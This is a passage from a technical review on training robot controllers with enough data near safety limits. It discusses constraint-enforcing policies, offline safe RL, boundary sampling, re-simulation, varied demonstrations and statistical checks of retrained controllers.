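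These are failures to finish a subtask, and a robot can fail this way without breaking a safety limit. A robot that starts in a familiar state can also drift into unfamiliar ones. Ahmed and Begum state that imitation policies often fail within their training distribution, and they attribute this to extreme sensitivity to starting conditions and to small errors that compound into drift. They use this claim to help motivate their monitor. The failure rate in their simulator, about 40 per cent of roughly 500 runs per task, does not measure how often this happens, because they deliberately moved the objects, added noise to the policy and pushed it toward the edge of its safe set.

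A controller can violate a constraint on the command itself without drifting. Suppose every demonstration moves a joint at 95 per cent of its speed limit, and the trained network's output has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the limit. About 16 per cent of its commands will then exceed the limit. More demonstrations at 95 per cent would help only if they shrank the error. Ordinary training penalises a command 3 per cent too fast and one 3 per cent too slow equally, and it adds no penalty for crossing the limit.

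*ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap for flow-matching policies, which turn random noise into a sequence of commands in several small steps. The method shortens any step that would cross a limit so that it ends on the limit. For example, if a value is 0.9, the limit is 1.0 and the next step would add 0.2, the method halves the step. If the limits are linear inequalities and the starting noise satisfies them, the final commands always do too. Because the same rule applies during training, the network can learn to steer along a limit instead of into it.

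Ma and colleagues report that every executed step satisfied the constraints. Over four tasks, the average success rate of one policy, π0.5, rose from 75.25 per cent to 80.25 per cent with position limits and 81.50 per cent with both position and speed limits. The rate for a second policy, Fast-WAM, fell slightly, from 83.25 per cent to 82.00 and 83.00 per cent respectively. The method removed these violations without adding demonstrations. Thin coverage may still have contributed to them, because a rule that blocks every forbidden command removes violations whatever their cause. A limit on each command also would not protect the braking robot, which can collide even when every acceleration it commands is permitted.

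*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on sampling error. Its method, FOCAL, learns from a fixed log. At each step, FOCAL uses a network to generate 16 candidate actions from random numbers, discards those that a learned safety estimate marks as unsafe, and executes the remaining one with the highest expected reward. Near the estimated safety boundary, it also narrows the spread of the random numbers, which keeps the candidates closer to typical actions.

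They compared this adjustable spread with three fixed spreads and changed nothing else. In a task where a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards, the average cost per episode was 1.36 to 1.63 times the permitted amount with the fixed spreads and 0.80 times with the adjustable one. The training data cannot explain this difference, which appears only when the controller runs. The size of the effect is uncertain because the result for the adjustable spread had a standard deviation of 0.33 across three training runs.

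A controller can also learn the wrong behaviour from a log that covers states near a limit densely. Keswani and colleagues trained a behaviour-cloning controller on a log from HalfCheetah, a running robot that must stay below a speed limit. The controller incurred almost 18 times the permitted constraint cost, while FOCAL, trained on the same log, incurred none. Fewer than 3 per cent of the log's trajectories stay below the speed limit throughout, so a controller that copies them will break it too. Adding more trajectories of the same kind would increase the count of near-limit states without correcting this fault.

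### Training on the lowest-cost trajectories

Keswani and colleagues also ran a removal experiment to see how FOCAL behaves when its data contain few violations. Fewer than 3 per cent of the original trajectories had zero cost, which was too few to train on. They instead kept the 20 per cent of trajectories with the lowest total cost in each of three tasks, all with a speed limit, and retrained. The return measures task performance, and 1 is the best episode in the log. The permitted cost is 10 per episode.

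| Robot | Trajectories kept | Average cost of the kept trajectories | Return, all data | Return, kept data | Cost after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 449 | 10.46 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 448 | 18.87 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 499 | 10.79 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

FOCAL stayed within the cost threshold on all three tasks, but its return was much lower on two of them. The kept data still contained plenty of experience of the limit, so this result is not evidence that a controller can stay safe with little such experience. The average kept trajectory exceeded the permitted cost. If each step above the speed limit costs 1, the Ant data alone still held about 4,700 such steps. Keswani and colleagues describe the coverage as reduced rather than absent.

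Total cost is also a poor measure of the number of near-constraint states. A robot that runs just below the speed limit for a whole episode has zero cost, yet every step lies in the near-constraint band. Selecting low-cost trajectories removes states beyond the limit but could raise the share of states just inside it. Counting steps by margin before and after the selection would show how the training data changed.

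Each retrained controller also had only a fifth of the original trajectories, so a lower return could come from having less data or from missing some kinds of trajectory. HalfCheetah is the only robot with a rough control. A random 25 per cent of its log gave a return of 0.90 and the lowest-cost 20 per cent gave 0.94, so selecting by cost did no visible harm there. Ant and Hopper have no such control, so the two causes can't be separated for them.

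The low returns on Ant and Hopper may still be a symptom of thin data. These robots earn reward by moving forward, so a controller that keeps well below the speed limit would have this combination of zero cost and low return. Keswani and colleagues expect limited coverage near the boundary to produce either violations or excessive caution. An engineer who counts only collisions would miss the caution, so it would also be worth logging when the braking robot stops two metres short of the wall.

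### Distance from the training trajectories

Fang and colleagues found a correlation between distance from the training data and failure. They studied Harness VLA, in which a language-model agent plans a task and calls a learned policy to move the robot arm. In almost every episode, the agent called the policy once from the arm's initial pose. If the task remained unfinished, the agent sometimes moved the arm or gripper itself and called the policy again. Episodes with such a later call succeeded 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for the others.

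The 187 later calls began, on average, 80.1 millimetres from the nearest training trajectory. This suggests, but does not establish, that the policy failed because the agent restarted it in unfamiliar places. Fang and colleagues compare this distance with 25.5 millimetres for the first calls in their own system, but give no distance for the episodes with a 90.6 per cent success rate. They also had to infer which demonstrations the policy had trained on, because its developers had not documented them.

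Difficulty could account for much of the gap. The agent made a later call only after an earlier one had left the task unfinished, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that episodes with later calls may have been harder.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 70 of 100 episodes are easy, with a 95 per cent chance of success at each call, and 30 are hard, with a 30 per cent chance. Distance makes no difference, and the agent calls the policy a second time whenever the first call fails. On average, 75.5 episodes succeed at the first call. The other 24.5 need a second call, and because 21 of them are hard, only 39 per cent succeed at it. Episodes with a later call would do far worse than the rest, even though coverage had no effect.

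A better comparison would set the starting distances in advance. Fang and colleagues did something close to this with their own policy, starting it from poses they had set. It succeeded in at least 82.2 per cent of trials that began within 40 millimetres of the training trajectories, and in 59.1 per cent of those that began more than 60 millimetres away. These trials weren't selected because of earlier failures, so the drop is better evidence that distance matters. However, the distant starts may not have come from the same mix of subtasks as the near ones, so the drop isn't a clean estimate of the effect of distance. Running every subtask at every distance would remove this problem.

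Harness VLA's success over 50 tasks rose from 72.0 to 86.0 per cent when the agent had to bring the gripper close to the object and then call the policy for one short piece of the task. The policy and its training data were the same in both versions, so the gain came from how the agent used the policy. Possible reasons include starting closer to the training data, shorter calls and a check after each call.

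Their distance measure covers only the gripper's position. In one failed episode of their own system, the agent could not reach an alarm clock from directly above, so it tilted the gripper. None of the starting states in training had a tilted gripper. The policy then only lifted the gripper, and later attempts tipped the clock over. A plot of failure against position alone could place this episode close to the training data, wrongly leading an analyst to look for the cause elsewhere.

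## Adding near-constraint data and checking the result

When the diagnosis points to missing examples, the way to get them depends on whether the log already contains the needed states and on who or what can supply the right action in the states it lacks.

### Reweighting the existing data

The easiest remedy is to have the training program draw the rare steps more often, without collecting new data. Suppose the engineer gives the 20 fast steps in the braking robot's million-step log a weight of 300. Without the weight, accelerating on those steps instead of braking adds about 3 per cent to the controller's average loss. With the weight, the error on those steps is almost ten times the error on all the other steps together, so training will probably correct it. The steps' weighted training share rises from 0.002 to 0.6 per cent, and the visitation ratio of the fast cell falls from 5,000 to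 about 17.

After reweighting, all 20 steps still come from one hard stop with 9 centimetres to spare, and the log still has no fast approach with 2 or 5 centimetres left. Reweighting can therefore correct wrong outputs on the recorded steps, but correcting errors between those steps requires new states.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, calculate how correlation between training examples limits the benefit of adding more. Their formula for the variance of an averaged gradient has the same form as the correction for trials that share a session, but ρ is the average correlation between the gradients of different examples. Ten uncorrelated examples cut the variance to 0.1 of its value for a single example. Ten examples with a correlation of 0.5 cut it only to 0.55, and ten copies of one example do not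 reduce it at all. Ten hard stops from nearly the same speed and margin would probably be strongly correlated, so the last nine would add little to the first. He, Tian and colleagues did not measure the correlation for real robot controllers, so it is unknown.

### Varied examples against repeated ones

They did run a small experiment on variety, using a network that sorts points on a plane into two classes, with no robot involved. Most points are classed by which side of a central line they lie on, but ten small regions near the line break that rule and represent the critical cases.

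Two training pools each supply 10 critical points and 100 ordinary points per pass. Pool A takes its critical points from one region and its ordinary points from ten. Pool B takes one critical point from each of the ten critical regions and all its ordinary points from a single region. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten training runs.

| Test points | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Nine critical regions absent from Pool A | 45.4% | 77.2% |
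| Ordinary points | 92.4% | 70.8% |

Pool B included the nine regions, so the first row shows the benefit of covering them but does not measure generalisation to new ones. Pool B's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points in both rows.

The loss on ordinary points comes from the design. Each pool has eleven regions in total, which treats finding a new kind of scenario as the main difficulty and leaves Pool B with only one ordinary region. A third pool with ten critical and ten ordinary regions would also fit into 110 points, and would show whether varied critical examples cause any loss when ordinary variety stays the same.

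The same paper reports tests on simulated robot arms that stack cubes and insert pegs while random forces push them. He, Tian and colleagues trained a model to predict which forces would make the current controller fail, then collected more data under those forces. After 12 rounds, the average failure rate had fallen from 5.84 to 2.34 per cent, compared with 3.36 per cent after 12 rounds with randomly chosen forces. Each figure for a retrained controller comes from 25,000 test runs per task. These rates count unfinished tasks, not constraint violations. The guided method also reweighted the data it collected, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing which forces to collect data under.

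### Ways to add states

The table compares six ways to obtain near-constraint data.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reset a simulator to band states | A simulator that accepts chosen states, and a source of good actions | Simulator errors matter most near the limit |
| Compute trajectories that barely stay safe | Differentiable equations for the robot and the constraint | Errors in the equations move the trajectories |
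| Mix boundary and uniform samples | A boundary computed beforehand | Ordinary driving gets a smaller share |
| Re-simulate near-boundary cases with the safest action | Saved simulator states and true safety labels | The "safest" action may be a poor one |
| Reward exploration near a boundary | A smooth measure of closeness | The robot may stop at one point on the boundary |
| Collect varied demonstrations | A person and a robot | Operator time, and no control over exact margins |

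### Resetting and re-simulating

Resetting starts training from the same kind of states as a boundary-focused test, but the training and test starts should be drawn separately. The engineer places the simulated robot 1.05 metres from the wall at 2 m/s and lets training continue from there. A reinforcement learning algorithm then has to learn that braking works, while imitation learning needs a source for the action, such as the full-braking rule, a human operator, or a safety filter that labels synthetic states.

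The episode should end when the robot stops. A robot that brakes fully from 2 m/s comes to rest after 20 steps, and only five of those steps are above 1.5 m/s. If the episode runs to 200 steps, each reset adds 180 steps of standing still in front of the wall to a cell that was already full.

An engineer without a simulator can start runs inside a learned model of the robot. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter this way in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. The imagined runs do not have to start from the same states as the real task, so the team chooses more informative ones. During training on two simulated systems, a pole on a cart and a walking robot, their method had at least a hundred times fewer failures than established methods for safe reinforcement learning. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting states from the rest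 of the method.

A learned model is least reliable where it has little data, which may include the near-constraint states that the engineer wants to add. Eisele and colleagues therefore train the filter to avoid states where the model is uncertain as well as states that lead to failure. The uncertain region shrinks and the filter allows more as the robot collects real data, but at first it would keep the robot out of the thinly covered states.

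Re-simulation starts from existing cases. In *Learning to Nudge*, a simulated arm must push through bottles without tipping any by more than 15 degrees. The first data came from a controller that stepped back whenever a bottle approached that angle, so data near the limit was hard to obtain. The barrier function trained on this data marked many harmless pushes as unsafe, and the arm often froze.

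To correct this, the method reloads the saved state of the whole scene for each case close to the learned boundary. It then takes up to four steps, each with the safest action according to the barrier function, records whether a bottle tips too far, and retrains the function on the new labels. The process ran for 47 batches, and the training scenes held only 4 bottles. Tests used 4 to 40 bottles, with 100 runs per method at each density. The robot reached the goal safely more often with the refined function than with the unrefined one, especially in crowded scenes.

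The safest action comes from the function being corrected, so if the function picks a bad push, a recoverable state can be labelled "unsafe". A re-simulation that is too short can also produce wrong labels. Four steps of the braking robot last a fifth of a second, but a robot at 2 m/s takes a full second to stop. Labelling its states after four steps would mark some unrecoverable states as safe, so for this robot the run should continue until it stops or hits the wall.

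### Computing trajectories that barely stay safe

For a robot with known equations of motion, an engineer can calculate near-constraint trajectories instead of searching for them. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) do this for a racing car in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*. They use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that any optimal trajectory must satisfy, to characterise trajectories that touch the limit without crossing it.

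Such a trajectory must be moving parallel to the limit when it touches it, because otherwise it would cross. If h is the plain constraint and x_T the state at the moment of contact, the two conditions are

h(x_T) = 0 and ∇h(x_T) · dx/dt = 0,

where ∇h is the direction in which h increases fastest. The method samples random safe states and moves each one by gradient descent until it satisfies both conditions. From these contact points, it runs the equations of motion backward in time. Along the way it tracks a second vector, the costate, which gives the effect of a small change in each state variable on the constraint value at contact. At every moment, the command is the one that pushes the state furthest in the direction of the costate.

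For the braking robot, the plain constraint is the distance d, which changes at a rate of −v. The two conditions therefore give d = 0 and v = 0, which means that the robot touches the wall at zero speed. Before contact, any extra speed would reduce the final distance, so the best command is full braking at 2 m/s². Running backward for t seconds gives

v = 2t and d = t².

One second before contact, the robot is 1 metre away and moving at 2 m/s. Eliminating t gives d = v²/4, which is the curve d = v²/(2a), with a = 2 m/s², that separates recoverable from unrecoverable states. The method finds the whole curve from one contact point, whereas uniform sampling would place only scattered points near it. The engineer can fill the band inside the curve by repeating the calculation with the limit moved 5 and 10 centimetres away from the wall.

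Dallas and colleagues applied the method to a car with eight state variables, including speed, sideslip and wheel angle. The car had to stay within 3 metres of the centre line of an oval track with 20-metre straights and turns with a 12-metre radius. They added the computed states to the training data of a network that approximates the safety value, and used the resulting filter to correct a driver's commands. They report, from simulation and experiments, that training converged faster, the failure rate fell and the learned safe set was more accurate. The filter takes about 3 milliseconds to run.

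This evidence comes from training a filter, not a task controller. The idea could carry over because each computed trajectory includes the commands that keep the robot safe, which could serve as demonstrations for a cloned controller. The engineer should still simulate each trajectory first. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a trajectory might break the constraint before it reaches the contact point.

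### Mixing boundary and uniform samples

Training only on computed boundary states would leave out ordinary driving. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, use both kinds of state to train a controller that steers a simulated car along a planned path between obstacles. For each time step, they compute a set of states around the path from which some permitted command leads into the next step's set. They sample 60 states near the edge of each set and 40 uniformly inside it, taking more near the edge because those states are further from the path and harder to steer back.

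Training does not require anyone to demonstrate the right action, because the loss measures how far the car would land from the centre of the next set, which a model of the car can calculate. In each of three scenarios, all 1,000 simulated runs avoided the obstacles and reached the target, but they do not show how much the edge samples contributed. The controller still succeeded when the starting set was 30 per cent larger, so the edge of such a set is not the safety limit.

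If the engineer draws the braking robot's distances up to 10 metres and speeds up to 4 m/s uniformly, 1 per cent of the states fall in the 10-centimetre band. Adding boundary samples in Xu and colleagues' 60:40 proportion would raise that share to about 60 per cent. The boundary-focused test spent 30 per cent of its steps in the band, so the visitation ratio would fall to 0.5. Training would then visit the band twice as often as the test did, leaving a smaller share of the data for ordinary driving.

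### Rewarding exploration near a boundary

A robot can also collect the data itself if its reward includes a bonus for being near a boundary. The simplest bonus depends only on the state and tends to fail. Suppose the braking robot earns a bonus at every step with a margin below 10 centimetres. It can maximise the bonus by driving slowly to the wall and staying there, which produces thousands of parked steps and no fast approaches.

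In *Escaping Offline Pessimism*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) simulated a point robot moving on a plane and gave it a bonus for being at a boundary. The robot stayed in a small cluster of positions. The boundary was a chosen level of uncertainty about the simulator's accuracy, not a safety limit.

They replaced it with a reward for movement, which rewards the robot for moving toward the chosen level from either side and then for moving along it. The robot then circled the uncertain region and visited states all along its edge. When they added a reward for reaching a goal, it circled first and headed for the goal near the end of the episode. They did five training runs and specified the uncertainty by hand, so the experiment does not test how well the method works with an estimated uncertainty.

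Replacing the uncertainty with a constraint margin would not always work, because the method assumes that the robot can keep moving along the boundary. The braking robot can hold its margin constant only by braking fully or standing still, so it can follow the boundary toward lower speeds until it stops, and then it has to back away and start again. In more than two dimensions, the robot can also move along a boundary in many directions, and Roknilamouki and colleagues warn that it may settle into one loop and leave the rest of the boundary unexplored.

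### Varied demonstrations on a real arm

The methods above rely on a simulator or a model, but a person can demonstrate varied behaviour on the robot itself. Huang and colleagues tested this with the two vision-language-action models whose performance suffered when a safety filter pushed the arm off its usual path. Each training set combined the same 50 ordinary demonstrations with 150 more. In the ordinary set, the added demonstrations followed the direct path. In the "diverse" set, the operator used curved paths and paths offset left or right, with no obstacle in the way. In the "avoidance" set, an obstacle blocked the direct path, and the operator moved the arm over it or around either side.

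The table gives the percentage of runs in which the arm finished the task without a collision. Each figure comes from 20 runs, and an obstacle blocked the path in every run.

| Added demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T N1.5, sponge | GR00T N1.5, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | yes | 5 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Diverse | yes | 65 | 75 | 75 | 70 |
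| Avoidance | yes | 75 | 90 | 75 | 90 |

Huang and colleagues summarise the result as a rise in safe success from 0 to 90 per cent, but that comparison changes both the filter and the data. The lower three rows use the same filter, and there the effect of the data is large in all four columns. The differences between the diverse and avoidance sets are much less certain, because 90 per cent in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 68 to 99 per cent.

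Further tests support the role of variety. With only 50 added demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still succeeded safely in at least 50 per cent of sponge runs with either varied set, compared with 5 per cent with the ordinary set. After training on 100 avoidance demonstrations from the sponge task and 100 ordinary ones from the drawer task, π0.5 succeeded safely in 65 per cent of drawer runs, although no drawer demonstration had shown how to avoid an obstacle.

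π0.5 still needed the filter after training on varied demonstrations. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80 per cent of runs after diverse training and 65 per cent after avoidance training. With obstacles unlike those in the training data, these rates fell to 50 and 35 per cent. With the filter on, π0.5 had no collisions in any of these cases.

Huang and colleagues prove that extra demonstrations bring the training data's visitation distribution closer to the one seen in deployment if the extra demonstrations are themselves closer to it than the ordinary ones. Counting steps by margin in the three datasets and in the filtered runs would help check whether this condition holds. It would also show whether the improvement came from near-constraint states or from greater variety elsewhere.

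### Accepting violations of limited size

Sometimes none of these methods can supply enough data near the limit. In 2023, Panagiotis Vlantis, Leila Bridgeman and Michael Zavlanos proposed a training method that does not need dense data there, for a robot of arbitrary shape moving on a plane among obstacles. The method allows a neural network controller to break the constraint but bounds the size of the violation.

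The method divides the state space into cells. For each cell, it computes a region that contains every state the robot could reach from that cell under the current network. The overlap between this region and the forbidden states bounds the violation, and training penalizes that overlap. The method also splits the cells from which the robot might leave the safe set, because smaller cells give a tighter bound.

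Splitting a cell can tighten the bound on how far a gripper could descend below a table's surface. Suppose a cell covers heights from 4 to 5 centimetres, and the network, updating its command ten times a second, commands descents of up to 60 centimetres per second there. The gripper could descend 6 centimetres before the next command, ending up to 2 centimetres below the surface. If the network exceeds 45 centimetres per second only in the upper half of the cell, an engineer can bound the halves separately. The gripper can end at most 0.5 centimetres below the surface from the lower half and 1.5 from the upper half, so the overall bound falls from 2 to 1.5 centimetres without any change to the network.

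Such a bound is useful if the engineer can leave that much room, for example by drawing the limit 2 centimetres above the real table. The calculation needs a model of the robot's motion, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. The bound also does not show how often violations occur.

Where no bound is available, an engineer can at least measure the size of violations, since a count alone doesn't distinguish small ones from large ones. *Learning to Nudge* reports that in its failed runs with 20 and 40 bottles, the largest tilt averaged 17.7 and 18.9 degrees, against a limit of 15. An arm that pushed straight through the clutter tipped bottles by 46 to 68 degrees on average.

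### Checking the retrained controller

The engineer should first recompute the visitation ratio with the same margin, band widths and cells. Suppose they replace 300 of the braking robot's 5,000 ordinary episodes with fast approaches, each of which adds 20 fast steps in the band. The fast cell now has 6,020 steps and a ratio of about 17. Giving the one original hard stop a weight of 300 produced the same ratio. The two datasets differ in how many separate episodes supply the fast steps, 301 instead of 1, and in the counts in narrower slices of the band.

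The test share can also change, because the retrained controller produces its own test steps. If it brakes earlier and spends half as many steps in the fast cell, the ratio halves even if the training data stay the same. A comparison of the two datasets should therefore use the test share from one fixed set of recorded test runs.

The next step is a boundary-focused test with cases that did not guide the data collection. If the engineer recorded new data at the 50 starts where the old controller crashed, rerunning those starts mostly shows whether the new controller learned them. For example, the new controller might crash from 5 of those 50 starts, but from 20 of 100 fresh starts in the same cell, compared with 50 of the same 100 for the old controller. The engineer should report the fresh result. Some of the fresh cases should also differ in a way the new data did not cover, such as a different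 wall surface.

A test is not independent if one model chooses both the training data and the test cases, even if the test cases are fresh random draws. In two of five sets of experiments, He, Tian and colleagues used the same failure-prediction model for both, once with a four-legged robot on uneven ground and once with a real arm. They weighted the test results to correct for the sampling, so the estimated failure rate is right on average.

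A single test can still miss failures that the risk model fails to predict. For the four-legged robot, 99 per cent of the sampling probability can follow the predicted risk, with the other 1 per cent spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of terrain. A terrain that the model wrongly rates as harmless then appears about a hundred times less often than under uniform sampling. Data collection and testing would both tend to leave it out, and most tests would give a failure rate that is too low. The real-arm test had 50 trials, but because the weights were uneven it was only about as informative as 12 equally weighted trials.

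Finally, the engineer should compare ordinary performance with that of a controller trained further on the same amount of randomly chosen data. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark of 50 two-armed tasks, He, Tian and colleagues continued training a controller on guided data and, separately, on an equal amount of random data. Over 1,000 test episodes, the original controller failed in 14.4 per cent, the one with guided data in 16.3 per cent and the one with random data in 20.7 per cent. Since random data raised the failure rate more, the 1.9-point rise with guided data is not evidence that critical examples are worse than ordinary ones.

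To remedy this, they kept the original controller and used the retrained one only when the predicted risk was high. The failure rate fell to 13.3 per cent. This method requires memory for two controllers. On RoboTwin, the risk prediction also uses the exact state of the objects from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate.

Running both versions from the same starts also shows differences in individual episodes that the average does not. The combined system succeeded in 19 episodes where the original failed, and failed in 8 where the original succeeded. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5 per cent of the time.

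The test on ordinary trips also has to be large enough to detect a small rise in failures. If the braking robot used to fail on 2 per cent of ordinary trips and now fails on 4 per cent, 100 trips with each controller would probably not reveal the change, because the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 percentage points. With 1,000 trips each, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points. A warehouse that makes 10,000 ordinary trips a month would have 200 more failed trips each month, so the larger test is worth running before the new controller replaces the old one.
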